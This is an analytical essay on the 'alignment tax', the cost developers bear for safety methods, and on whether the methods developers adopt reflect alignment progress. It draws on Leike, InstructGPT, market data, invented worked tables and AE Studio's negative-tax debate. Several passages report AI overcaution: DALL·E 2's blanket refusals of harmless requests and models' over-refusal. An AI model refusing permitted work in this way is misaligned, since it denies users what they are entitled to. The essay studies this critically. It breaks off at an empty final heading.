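# Do AI developers adopt only the safety methods that cost them little? Selection by cost and what adoption shows about alignment progress

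## What an alignment tax is and how it is measured

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. It has produced many methods for training, testing and supervising models. AI developers, the companies that train large models and sell access to them, use only some of these methods. Researchers disagree about whether a developer's use of a safety method shows that alignment research is advancing, and much of the disagreement is about what the method costs the developer. This cost is usually called the alignment tax.

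Researchers use the word "aligned" in several senses. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, called a system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained models to act on the user's intentions, including unspoken ones such as the wish for a true answer. Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on that paper, has used a narrower sense, in which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it sometimes fails. Both papers dealt with the language models of their time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, and Askell and colleagues shared the concern that aligning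 extremely capable AI will be a different kind of task. A low alignment tax for making a chatbot helpful may therefore be weak evidence about the tax for aligning its successors.

A developer adopts a method when it uses the method to train, test or run a model that it deploys. Publishing a paper on the method does not count. The adopted set is all the methods that developers use in this way, while the field's output is everything that alignment research has produced, used or not. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was part of the field's output for years before OpenAI used it on language models that it served to customers. Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to summarising text.

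RLHF trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of text. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. Developers can repeat the ranking and reinforcement learning on each improved model. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the models towards the stated preferences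 of one group of people, mostly the raters and the researchers who instructed them.

### The tax and two ways of dealing with it

An alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building an equally capable system without that effort. According to the reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, this cost can include developers' time, extra computation and weaker performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Real cases presumably lie in between.

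The argument behind the term "alignment tax" is older than the chatbots people now apply it to. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that aligning an advanced AI takes extra code and testing and rules out doing everything the fastest way. He compared two projects with the same ideas and computing resources. One takes every shortcut, and the other hurries but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He supported this mostly by analogy to space probes, which engineers check far more thoroughly than things they could fix later because nobody can repair a probe after launch. His estimate is a reasonable prior, but it isn't based on measurement.

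In a 2019 talk, "Current work in AI alignment", whose text appeared in April 2020, Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. An entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, summarises them. The first is to get the tax paid, either by persuading individual companies or governments to pay it or by helping a group of them coordinate so that all pay it. The second is to reduce the tax. Researchers can speed up work on the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align, or they can find ways to align the kinds that developers already use.

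A developer will adopt a safety method when its alignment tax is no higher than the product value the developer is willing to give up for the gain in safety. A method can therefore spread because developers became willing to give up more, because researchers lowered its tax, or because its tax was always low. A list of the methods in use does not distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires some measure of the tax.

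### Leike's three taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, split the tax into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax, which can be estimated separately.

A model has a performance tax on a capability if alignment makes it worse at that capability. Leike's example from the market is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safety measures that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures and spread more widely. Leike added that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

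The development tax is the money and effort spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation, and pay for human raters. Leike guessed that the total for InstructGPT was roughly 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Computation must have been a small part of that, because the main training runs for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3 had needed. Most of the development tax does not depend on the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of the cost of developing a larger one, although Leike thought that developers would in practice put more effort into aligning a more expensive model.

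The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. OpenAI needed about nine months for this with GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, it could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it could reuse data and code. He warned against extrapolating from that improvement, because once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need new techniques in which AI systems help the human raters. The infrastructure for those techniques was still being built.

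Leike thought each of the three taxes discourages adoption even when a developer has no rivals, because customers value a weaker model less, a high development cost deters investment, and every day of delay loses sales. Competition strengthens the effect, since customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. In that market, he judged, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Ouyang and colleagues had already written that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

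### Converting lost performance into compute

The usual measure of a performance tax is a difference between test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a general set of evaluations minus its score after safety training. The result depends heavily on the evaluations and on the model. For example, Askell and colleagues tried to align models using only a prompt of about 4,600 words of example conversations, placed before every request. Small models typically did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt than without it, while larger models performed about the same either way.

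A drop in a test score is also hard to convert into money, so Leike proposed converting it into extra computation. If a pretrained model reaches performance Z on some capability and its aligned version reaches only Z′, the aligned version is given more computation when it answers, until it also reaches Z. If that takes T% more computation than before, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computation is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a selection step keeps the best.

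In Leike's first example, the aligned model always needs best-of-2, so it does twice the work and the tax is 100%. In the second, it needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and the tax is 30%. If 100 tasks used to take one unit of computation each, 90 still take one unit and 10 now take four, for a total of 130 units. Leike originally put this tax at 40% by multiplying 4 by 10%, and a reader of the post noticed the error. The 40% figure includes the ten units that the hard tasks would have taken anyway. In general, if a fraction f of tasks needs best-of-n, the tax is f × (n − 1).

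The fraction f can matter more than the size of n. The standard objection to computation-heavy safety measures is that cheaper rivals will undercut any developer who pays for them. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, observed that this objection assumes the tax falls equally on every action. Gooen calculated that if a developer spends 100 times as much on only 0.1% of actions, the tax on the whole system is roughly 10% (the formula gives 9.9%). The approach depends on knowing which actions are dangerous, and Gooen conceded that it fails if risk is spread widely across tasks.

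Leike's conversion works only where more computation can restore what the model lost. It may not work for over-refusal, a model's refusal of harmless requests, because if the model declines a request every time, more attempts won't produce an answer. The examples also leave out the resources needed to choose among the answers. Measuring the tax in computation does suit safeguards outside the model, such as a misuse classifier (a separate model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content), because the burden they add is already computation.

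How large a tax is tolerable depends on what the system is for. Leike's main exception to the market's intolerance of alignment taxes was AI that does alignment research, because it has no competitor to lose customers to. If the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget before any tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%. Under assumptions like these, he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable. Delay would remain a serious problem, because if alignment work fell behind the growth in capabilities, the alternative would be to slow or pause AI progress.

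### Negative taxes and the two views

An alignment tax can also be negative, meaning that the safety method makes the product better. Some papers call this an alignment bonus. RLHF is the standard example. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, which "aren't trying to help you", even though the first version had become worse on some benchmarks. The same method can therefore have a positive tax on a translation test and a negative one when judged by customer preference, so anyone who reports a tax should say how it was measured.

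Some definitions rule out a zero or negative tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance", but whether the loss is inevitable is an empirical question. The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues nearly the opposite, that the old prediction of a significant tax looks increasingly unlikely.

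Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, defines the tax mathematically. The definition assumes that a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, has one direction that corresponds to safety and others that correspond to particular capabilities. Alignment training shifts this activity by a limited amount, the budget B. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of the capability directions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If every capability must stay exactly the same, the largest possible gain in safety is B√(1 − τ). This gain is B when τ = 0, 90% of B when τ = 0.19, and zero when τ = 1.

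Because τ is a square, it measures how strongly safety and capability are entangled, but not whether they conflict, which is the tax people usually worry about, or reinforce each other. Young treats the second case separately: when improving a capability also partly improves safety, the gain in capability contributes to the gain in safety. The theory also allows a different tax rate for each task. One safety training method that Young discusses reduced performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks and by up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding. Young does not count such results as evidence for the theory, since many other models of the trade-off would fit them too.

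There are two opposing views of what adoption shows about alignment research. On one view, developers pick methods because they have a low alignment tax or improve the product, so the adopted methods are a biased sample of the field's output. That sample mostly shows what tax developers were willing to accept, and shows little about whether the field can solve problems whose solutions have a higher tax. On the other view, a method makes deployed systems safer only if some developer uses it, so progress in alignment consists of lowering the tax to a level that developers will accept. Wide use of a low-tax method is then a research success, while a high-tax method that nobody uses still needs work.

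## The view that the methods in use are a biased sample

The view that the methods in use are a biased sample depends on the claims that developers choose methods mainly by cost and that cheaper methods tend to be less valuable. The evidence for the first claim is better, and most of it concerns the market in which developers sell their models.

### How competition works against costly methods

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes a market in which several companies have pretrained models of about equal ability. If one company aligns its model more thoroughly and the model gets worse at translation, customers who need translation have a reason to switch to a rival. The company could restore the lost performance with extra computation, but its product would then cost more to run. Leike expects a product 10% more expensive than its competitors to lose many customers in the long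 run, so he thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. This argument assumes that nobody enforces the same alignment standards on every company. If someone did, all the companies would face the tax, and customers could not avoid it by switching.

Delay has a similar effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, warned that a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It also noted that many harms from AI fall on third parties. When someone uses AI to make intimate images of a person without consent, for example, the victim is usually not the customer. Customers may therefore be unwilling to pay for protection against such harms even when they care about the safety of their own use.

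*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several game-theoretic models of a related pressure, the advantage of being first. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken a competitor's incentive to be safe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In their model, the firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Competition might therefore discourage safety work most while the danger still seems small.

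*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some behavioural evidence. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race against an opponent. Their choices depended on the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. The game is much simpler than a company with a board, lawyers and customers, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size in the industry.

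### The DALL·E 2 example

Press reports from 2022 support Leike's comparison of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 with its less restricted competitors. According to SiliconANGLE (2022), DALL·E would not produce a realistic picture of President Biden, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney blocked some content but could generate faces and pornography. The Decoder reported that the chief executive of Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, claimed more than ten million daily users. In early September 2022, OpenAI had announced more than one million users for DALL·E 2. Both numbers came from the companies, and only Stability AI's was a daily count.

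Leike called this only a correlation because the products differed in other ways, and those differences were large. Stable Diffusion was open source, and by Stability AI's count developers had downloaded and licensed it 200,000 times. OpenAI kept DALL·E behind a waiting list until late September 2022, and even then it offered no API for developers to build the generator into their own applications. Either difference could explain much of the gap in users, even if the safety restrictions had no effect.

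OpenAI later loosened its rules on images. When it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. Without clear guidelines, the model had previously refused requests such as making a person in a picture look heavier. Under the new policy, the model would depict public figures unless they opted out, while OpenAI kept tighter protections for people under 18.

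Jang wrote that employees of an AI company should not decide what people may create, that broad restrictions deprive users of benefits nobody counts, and that better techniques now let OpenAI identify harmful requests more accurately. She did not give competition as a reason, but The Decoder noted that competitors such as xAI restricted image generation less, which may have put pressure on OpenAI to keep pace. We can't tell from the public record which reasons mattered most. OpenAI may have become less willing to accept the drawbacks of restrictions, or it may have decided that the old ones prevented little harm. It may also have replaced a crude method with a better one that had fewer drawbacks.

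### How sensitive customers are

Market data offer mixed support for Leike's figure of 10%. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how businesses use language models through programming interfaces, using data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface. Customers clearly moved between models. A leading model usually held first place for only a few months. The top ten models in December 2025 had held just 20% of the market four months earlier, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point that year.

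Small price differences affected use less than one might expect from the market argument. Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity just above one, so a 10% higher price reduces use by slightly more than 10% and leaves the seller's revenue almost unchanged. They used daily price differences between companies that host the same model, where switching should be especially easy. But they call the estimate preliminary, and it covers only the short run, whereas Leike was concerned with customers who leave over a longer period.

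The comparison between open and closed models is harder to reconcile with a limit of 10%. Open models, which anyone can download and host, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but accounted for less than 30% of the text that customers processed. Many customers were therefore paying about ten times as much for something that benchmarks do not measure, such as reliability or familiarity. Safety might be part of the reason, although the data do not show this.

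A loss of capability may matter more than a higher price, at least for some customers. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers relied on models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used much less capable ones. A safety method that made a model 10% worse at coding could be very expensive for its developer, while the same loss in translation might go almost unnoticed. A general limit of 10% therefore looks too strict. The claim that costly safety methods put a developer at a disadvantage still holds, but how large the disadvantage is depends on which capability suffers and who is buying.

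Competition can also encourage safety work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a provider that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the model, the provider decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can then add their own safety training before they compete for customers. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. The provider may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full benefit of its work.

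Tsoy modelled only ordinary errors, not catastrophic risks, and assumed that additional safety training never makes the product less useful. With those limits, the result supports the view that the methods in use are a biased sample. Customers reward a provider for preventing failures that hurt them, so the market favours safety methods that deal with visible, everyday errors. A developer has much less market incentive to prevent a rare disaster whose victims would mostly be people who aren't its customers.

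### A rule for adoption

Competition is one of several influences on a developer, and Buck Shlegeris described the developer's choice more generally in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (June 2026), published by Redwood Research, which studies how to reduce the risks from AI systems that may be misaligned. In his account, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of a system's usefulness for safety, called its safety budget, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants the system to be safer then has much the same two options that Christiano described, which are to make safety measures reduce usefulness less or to persuade the developer to increase its safety budget. A developer with a large budget might refuse to deploy a model at all.

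Shlegeris had two kinds of developer in mind. One shares the safety researchers' beliefs and values but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. The other cares less about the risks but gives way to people who do, such as valuable employees who could threaten to quit. As long as those employees can choose the concessions, they will ask for the measures that offer the most safety relative to the burden on the developer, and the developer will end up with an efficient set of measures.

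The adoption decision fits in a single inequality. Let c be the net cost of a method, measured in product value, so that c is negative if the method improves the product. Let s be the method's safety value, and let w be the developer's willingness to pay, the amount of product value that it will give up for one unit of safety value. The developer adopts the method if

c ≤ w × s.

A method that costs nothing or improves the product always passes, even if its safety value is tiny or w is zero. A method with a positive cost passes only if it gives at least 1/w units of safety for each unit of cost. Leike's argument implies that competition raises c, because a drop in performance also drives customers away. Competition may also lower w, since a developer that is struggling to keep up has fewer resources to spare for safety. Conversely, Shlegeris argues that more powerful developers will spend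 more on safety if they take the risks seriously and extra capability brings them diminishing returns. He expects this effect to be weaker in practice because capability advances spread between companies.

Shlegeris also warned that developers may not choose by cost efficiency at all. Much of the pressure on them comes from regulators, governments, the public and employees who have not thought much about the risks. A developer that wants to calm its employees will take the measures that calm them most for the least cost. If outside assessors have to justify their findings to an important audience, the developer will concentrate on whatever the assessors can justify. Legislators must choose measures in advance, prefer ones that outsiders can verify, and face lobbying over the details. In all these cases, whether a developer uses a measure depends only loosely on how much it improves safety.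 Shlegeris thinks these cases are plausibly more important than the ones his model fits.

The inequality can account for part of this warning if s stands for the safety value that the developer, or whoever is pressuring it, believes the method has. A method might then pass because it is easy to explain and check, while a better one fails because nobody outside the company understands it. The adopted methods would be biased towards those that are easy to understand as well as those that cost little. For the same reason, a developer may sometimes adopt a costly method that does little good.

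### Six invented methods

The table shows, with invented numbers, when the inequality produces a misleading sample. It lists the cost and safety value of six methods for a developer whose willingness to pay is 0.5. The last two columns keep the costs the same but assign the safety values differently.

| Method | Cost c | Safety value s | Highest acceptable cost (0.5 × s) | Adopted? | Reassigned s | Adopted? |
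|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| B | −1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | No | 2 | No |
| E | 8 | 6 | 3 | No | 6 | No |
| F | 12 | 8 | 4 | No | 4 | No |

With the original values, the developer adopts A, B and C, whose mean safety value is 5/3, or about 1.67. The mean for all six methods is 4, so someone who judged alignment research by what this developer uses would conclude that a typical method is worth less than half the true average. The developer's choices are consistent with its priorities, because it requires at least 2 units of safety per unit of cost. F offers the most safety of any method but only 0.67 units per unit of cost, while C offers 4.

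With the reassigned values, the developer adopts the same three methods. Their mean safety value is now 4, which is also the mean of all six, so the adopted set represents the field accurately. The developer still selected by cost, but the correlation between cost and value is now 0.11. It was 0.99 in the original case, where the more expensive methods were almost always the more valuable ones. Selection by cost therefore misleads about safety value only where the two are related. It can also make the field look better than it is. If the safety values from A to F were 8, 6, 5, 2, 2 and 1, the developer would again adopt A, B and C, and their mean would be 6.33, although the mean of all six would still be 4.

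The inequality also favours valuable methods, because it includes s. Among methods with the same positive cost, the developer adopts the more valuable ones. If cost and value were unrelated, the adopted methods would be slightly better on average than the field's output as a whole. The biased-sample view therefore holds only if valuable methods tend to cost more, and this tendency is strong enough to outweigh the effect.

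If "safety value" means the reduction of serious risks, the more valuable methods may have the higher net cost. A method that corrects errors customers see every day earns back some of its cost through a better product, whereas one that guards against a rare and serious failure earns back very little, because customers do not notice a disaster that has not happened. But part of a method's cost has little obvious connection with safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the difficulty of implementing a method as part of the alignment tax, along with any loss of capability. The method it proposes needs no new algorithms, since it adds synthetic text to developers' existing training data. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do see a connection. They tentatively argue that methods which fit easily into current training fail under almost all the same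 conditions as one another, while costlier ones do not.

### Why a new adoption has several possible causes

The same example shows that a change in the adopted set may not reveal its cause. With the original values, the developer rejects D because it costs 4 and the highest acceptable cost is 2.5. If researchers reduce the cost of D to 2, the developer adopts it. If the cost stays at 4 but willingness to pay rises from 0.5 to 1, perhaps after a public scandal or a new law, the highest acceptable cost of D rises to 5 and the developer also adopts it. It still rejects E and F, whose costs of 8 and 12 exceed their new limits of 6 and 8.

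In both cases, an outsider would see that the developer used A, B and C last year and uses A, B, C and D this year, and that the mean safety value of the adopted set has risen from 1.67 to 2.5. In the first case alignment research made progress, at least on the opposing view that progress consists of lowering the cost of safety. In the second case the methods were as good and as expensive as before, but the developer's priorities changed. The outsider can tell the cases apart only by measuring D's cost separately or by finding out why the developer's willingness to accept costs changed.

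Beliefs can have the same effect. If the developer came to think that D was worth 8 rather than 5, it would accept a cost of up to 4 and adopt the method, although neither D nor the developer's willingness to pay had changed. Better evidence about the risk could produce this belief, and so could a persuasive but wrong presentation. Shlegeris regards evidence that convinces developers of a risk as a main way to get them to spend more on safety, so on his account research could change which methods developers use without producing a new one.

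### How much an adoption reveals

Adoption can also be evidence about whether a single method reduces serious risk. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often developers adopt methods that reduce serious risk than similar methods that don't.

Suppose that 200 methods improve the product and that half of them also reduce serious risk. Developers want these methods for commercial reasons, so assume that they adopt 95 of the 100 that reduce serious risk and 90 of the 100 that don't. Of the 185 adopted methods, 95 reduce serious risk, which is 51%. Learning that developers use one of these methods should raise an observer's estimate of the chance that it reduces serious risk only from 50% to 51%.

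*What just happened?*, an essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, argues that the early papers applying RLHF to language models contain very little that would distinguish them from the work of a "prescient capabilities-maximizer", someone who foresaw how AI would develop and wanted only to make it more powerful. If that is right, the companies' development and use of RLHF is weak evidence about whether it reduced serious risk. Even *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which defends methods that improve the product, says that the leading companies probably adopted RLHF because competition made it necessary rather than out of concern about extreme risks. People on both sides can therefore accept that its adoption is such weak evidence. RLHF may still be effective, and researchers can test its effects directly, whatever the companies' reasons for using it.

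Adoption is stronger evidence that a method reduces serious risk when the method is costly. Assume again that there are 200 methods, half of which reduce serious risk, but that all of them make the product worse or more expensive. Developers adopt 30% of the methods that reduce serious risk and only 2% of the others, since they have little reason to accept the cost of a method they don't believe in. That makes 32 adopted methods, of which 30, or 94%, reduce serious risk. Seeing developers adopt a costly method therefore raises an observer's estimate that it reduces serious risk from 50% to 94%, even though developers adopt far fewer of these methods.

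Under the same assumptions, a costly method's lack of adoption is weak evidence against it. Developers leave 70 methods unused that reduce serious risk and 98 that don't, so learning that a method is unused lowers the observer's belief that it reduces serious risk only from 50% to 42% (70 out of 168). A long list of unused methods is therefore compatible with a field that has produced a great deal of value, but also with one that has produced much less, so the biased-sample view cannot by itself support optimism about the methods that developers leave out.

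The result for costly methods depends heavily on the assumption that developers rarely adopt costly methods that don't work. Shlegeris's warning gives a reason to doubt this. If regulators and employees often press for measures that look reassuring, developers might adopt 15% of the costly methods that do not reduce serious risk. Adoption would then raise the observer's confidence that a costly method reduces serious risk from 50% to 67%, rather than to 94%, because developers would use 30 effective methods and 15 ineffective ones. If developers adopted ineffective methods at the same 30% rate as effective ones, adoption would give no information about whether a costly method reduces serious risk.

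## The view that cheap, adoptable methods are what progress should produce

Opponents of the biased-sample view count a method's cost as part of its value, because an unused method protects nobody. They therefore think alignment researchers should aim for methods that developers will want to adopt.

### The low-tax aim in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues set out this aim in drawing lessons for alignment research from their work on InstructGPT. They argued that if developers avoid techniques with a high alignment tax, the companies that build future, highly capable systems will have an incentive to leave those systems unaligned. To prevent this, they wrote, "there is a need for alignment techniques that have low alignment tax", and they thought their results were good news for RLHF as one such technique.

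"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes a first version of RLHF that made the model worse at some tests of reading and translation. Mixing in further training on ordinary text recovered most of the loss, and raters scored the model's answers as highly as before. This change taught the model nothing new about what people want, but it lowered the alignment tax and made RLHF easier to adopt, so on this view it was alignment progress. The paper also warns that the change might make undesirable behaviour more likely on some tasks if the ordinary text contained such behaviour, so making a method easier to adopt can also make it slightly less safe.

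Ouyang and colleagues had another reason to work on methods that developers can use immediately. Until then, alignment research had mostly consisted of theory, small artificial problems and training on public datasets. Applying a technique to models that customers use shows researchers whether it works, and Ouyang and colleagues considered this feedback essential for improving the technique. Adoption would then help research as well as the public. But this feedback is most informative about the everyday failures that customers notice.

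### AE Studio's case for a negative tax

The LessWrong entry treats a tax of zero as the best case. In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (September 2024), AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, proposed that a negative tax would be better still, because a developer that left out the safety method would then fall behind its competitors.

AE Studio wants this because it considers the commercial pull towards more powerful AI too strong for any realistic plan to ignore. Even a company with no interest in safety would have to adopt a technique that made models both safer and better. The best case AE Studio could imagine is a technique that eliminates existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) and is also a competitive necessity for anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence. Competition, which raises the cost of safety in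 Leike's argument, would then push developers to adopt the technique.

AE Studio claimed that some techniques improve the whole range of choices, so that a developer can have more of both performance and alignment than it could have had without them. Even with a very good technique, the developer might still have to choose between slightly more of one and slightly more of the other. AE Studio called the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic", acknowledged that robust techniques of this kind did not yet exist in practice, and warned that companies might present ordinary capability gains as safety work.

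Its main example was RLHF, which makes a model's answers less toxic and has spread because it also makes the model better at tasks and conversation. AE Studio quoted a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's researchers reported that their alignment training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) less capable. The researchers concluded that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability", which larger models learn more easily. If that is right, part of the tax disappears as models grow, without anyone working to reduce it. AE Studio noted that it is unclear how far this trend extends.

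The other examples have less evidence behind them. One is process supervision, which rewards a model for each step of its reasoning, not only for its final answer. AE Studio credited this technique with the gains of OpenAI's o1 models, including a fourfold improvement on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. But a reader pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it trained o1 this way. The other is a conjecture about "prosocial" algorithms such as empathy. AE Studio suspects that human brains already run them, and that an AI system whose own goals include other agents' interests would be more useful and less likely to want to harm people.

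A reader objected that an agent with one goal will always pursue it less effectively if it must also serve someone else's. AE Studio replied that this is why other people's interests should be among the agent's own goals. Giving the agent those goals removes its internal conflict, but a company might still earn more from a system that ignores everyone except the company's customers. For that company, the prosocial system would have a positive tax.

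RLHF is therefore the only one of these examples that developers had clearly adopted because it improved the product. It shows that a safety method can spread for that reason. But AE Studio conceded that RLHF "probably won't scale" to much more advanced systems, so even its advocates do not expect it to protect people from the systems they worry about most.

### What alignment researchers think

AE Studio's interest in the question came partly from a survey. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom AE Studio had recruited through a post on LessWrong. On a five-point agreement scale, about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment research with "some probability of also advancing capabilities", and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are "mutually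 exclusive goals". The participants had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities work than they were.

These answers only weakly support a negative tax. A reader observed that the wording was extreme, since "some probability" could be tiny and "mutually exclusive" allows no overlap. Someone who thinks alignment always carries some tax could reject both statements. Four months before AE Studio made its case, Berg and colleagues had interpreted the answers differently. They thought researchers expected capabilities to advance so quickly anyway that alignment work would add little, which could be true whether the tax was positive or negative.

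Other answers suggest that the participants were far from satisfied. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and they generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment. The sample also has limits. AE Studio described it as over one hundred grant-funded researchers, but it gave $40 to charity for each eligible participant, and the donations listed in its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* account for only 93 people. One critic, who had abandoned the survey halfway, suspected that it mostly attracted junior people. AE Studio replied that about 80% of participants had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing that work for more than a year.

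### Costing the useful and restrictive parts separately

Several readers of AE Studio's argument agreed that alignment and capabilities can advance together but disputed the idea of a negative tax. One argued that RLHF trains a model both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The reader doubted that the model would become less capable if the developer told its raters to reward only helpfulness. It might even seem better to customers, who often complain about refusals.

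Suppose a model is worth 100 to its developer before RLHF, 150 after RLHF for helpfulness alone, and 145 after RLHF for both helpfulness and refusals. The complete method adds 45, so any developer would adopt it. But the refusals reduce the model's value by 5, so a developer that could leave them out would keep them only if it was willing to give up that much for the safety they add. The wide use of RLHF therefore shows little about whether developers would accept a loss in product value for the refusals.

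InstructGPT shows that developers can separate the two parts. Ouyang and colleagues let their model give harmful or dishonest answers when users asked for them, and described its tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. They left refusal training to later work.

AE Studio replied by distinguishing techniques that can serve either alignment or capabilities, depending on how a developer applies them, from techniques whose capability gain is built into how they work. It put RLHF in the second group because companies that seem to care little about alignment use it. It also thought that refusals were a minor part of the difference between GPT-4 and the version of GPT-4 without RLHF. These points support the claim that RLHF as a whole improves the product, but the objection was about what a developer loses by adding refusals, and comparing those two versions doesn't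 isolate that loss. Measuring it would require comparing two models trained with RLHF, only one of which was trained to refuse.

The same reader suggested a better defence of AE Studio's position. Raters who receive no instructions about what to value will probably reward both ethical and helpful answers, and a developer that wanted only helpfulness would have to do extra work to separate the two. In the example, if that work cost 8, the developer would do better to keep the refusals, which cost 5. Safety benefits can spread this way because they are awkward to remove, but they would be at risk as soon as someone found a cheap way to do it.

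Another reader argued that a developer should compare alignment work with the best other use of the same money. Suppose $10 million of alignment work raises a product's value by 5, while spending the same amount on a larger training run would raise it by 8. The alignment work improves the product but still has a tax of 3. AE Studio replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. InstructGPT is good evidence for this reply. Raters preferred its smallest version to a GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many parameters, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' language tasks at the time, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

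### Why a low average cost may not be enough

Another objection, from a reader, is that AE Studio was looking at the wrong quantity. Even if alignment work makes systems more useful on average, safe advanced AI could still be harder to build than dangerous advanced AI, so the reader thought it "way too hasty" to treat the average gain as grounds for optimism.

Suppose that a safe system requires ten methods. Nine of them each add 1 to the product's value, and the tenth, which prevents a catastrophic failure, lowers it by 5. The average cost per method is −0.4, so alignment work as a whole improves the product. But a developer can adopt the nine profitable methods and leave out the tenth. Its system is then dangerous but worth 5 more than the safe one, and the difference would be the same if the other nine methods had cost nothing.

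AE Studio accepted this point and said it was not celebrating every capability gain that comes out of alignment research. It wanted techniques powerful enough that developers who care only about capability would choose them over other ways of getting similar gains without the safety benefit. In the example, this means finding a version of the tenth method that improves the product. That is a sensible goal, but AE Studio had no robust technique of this kind. The objection therefore weakens its claim that a negative tax is becoming likely more than its claim that one would be desirable.

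### Rinehart's argument about competition

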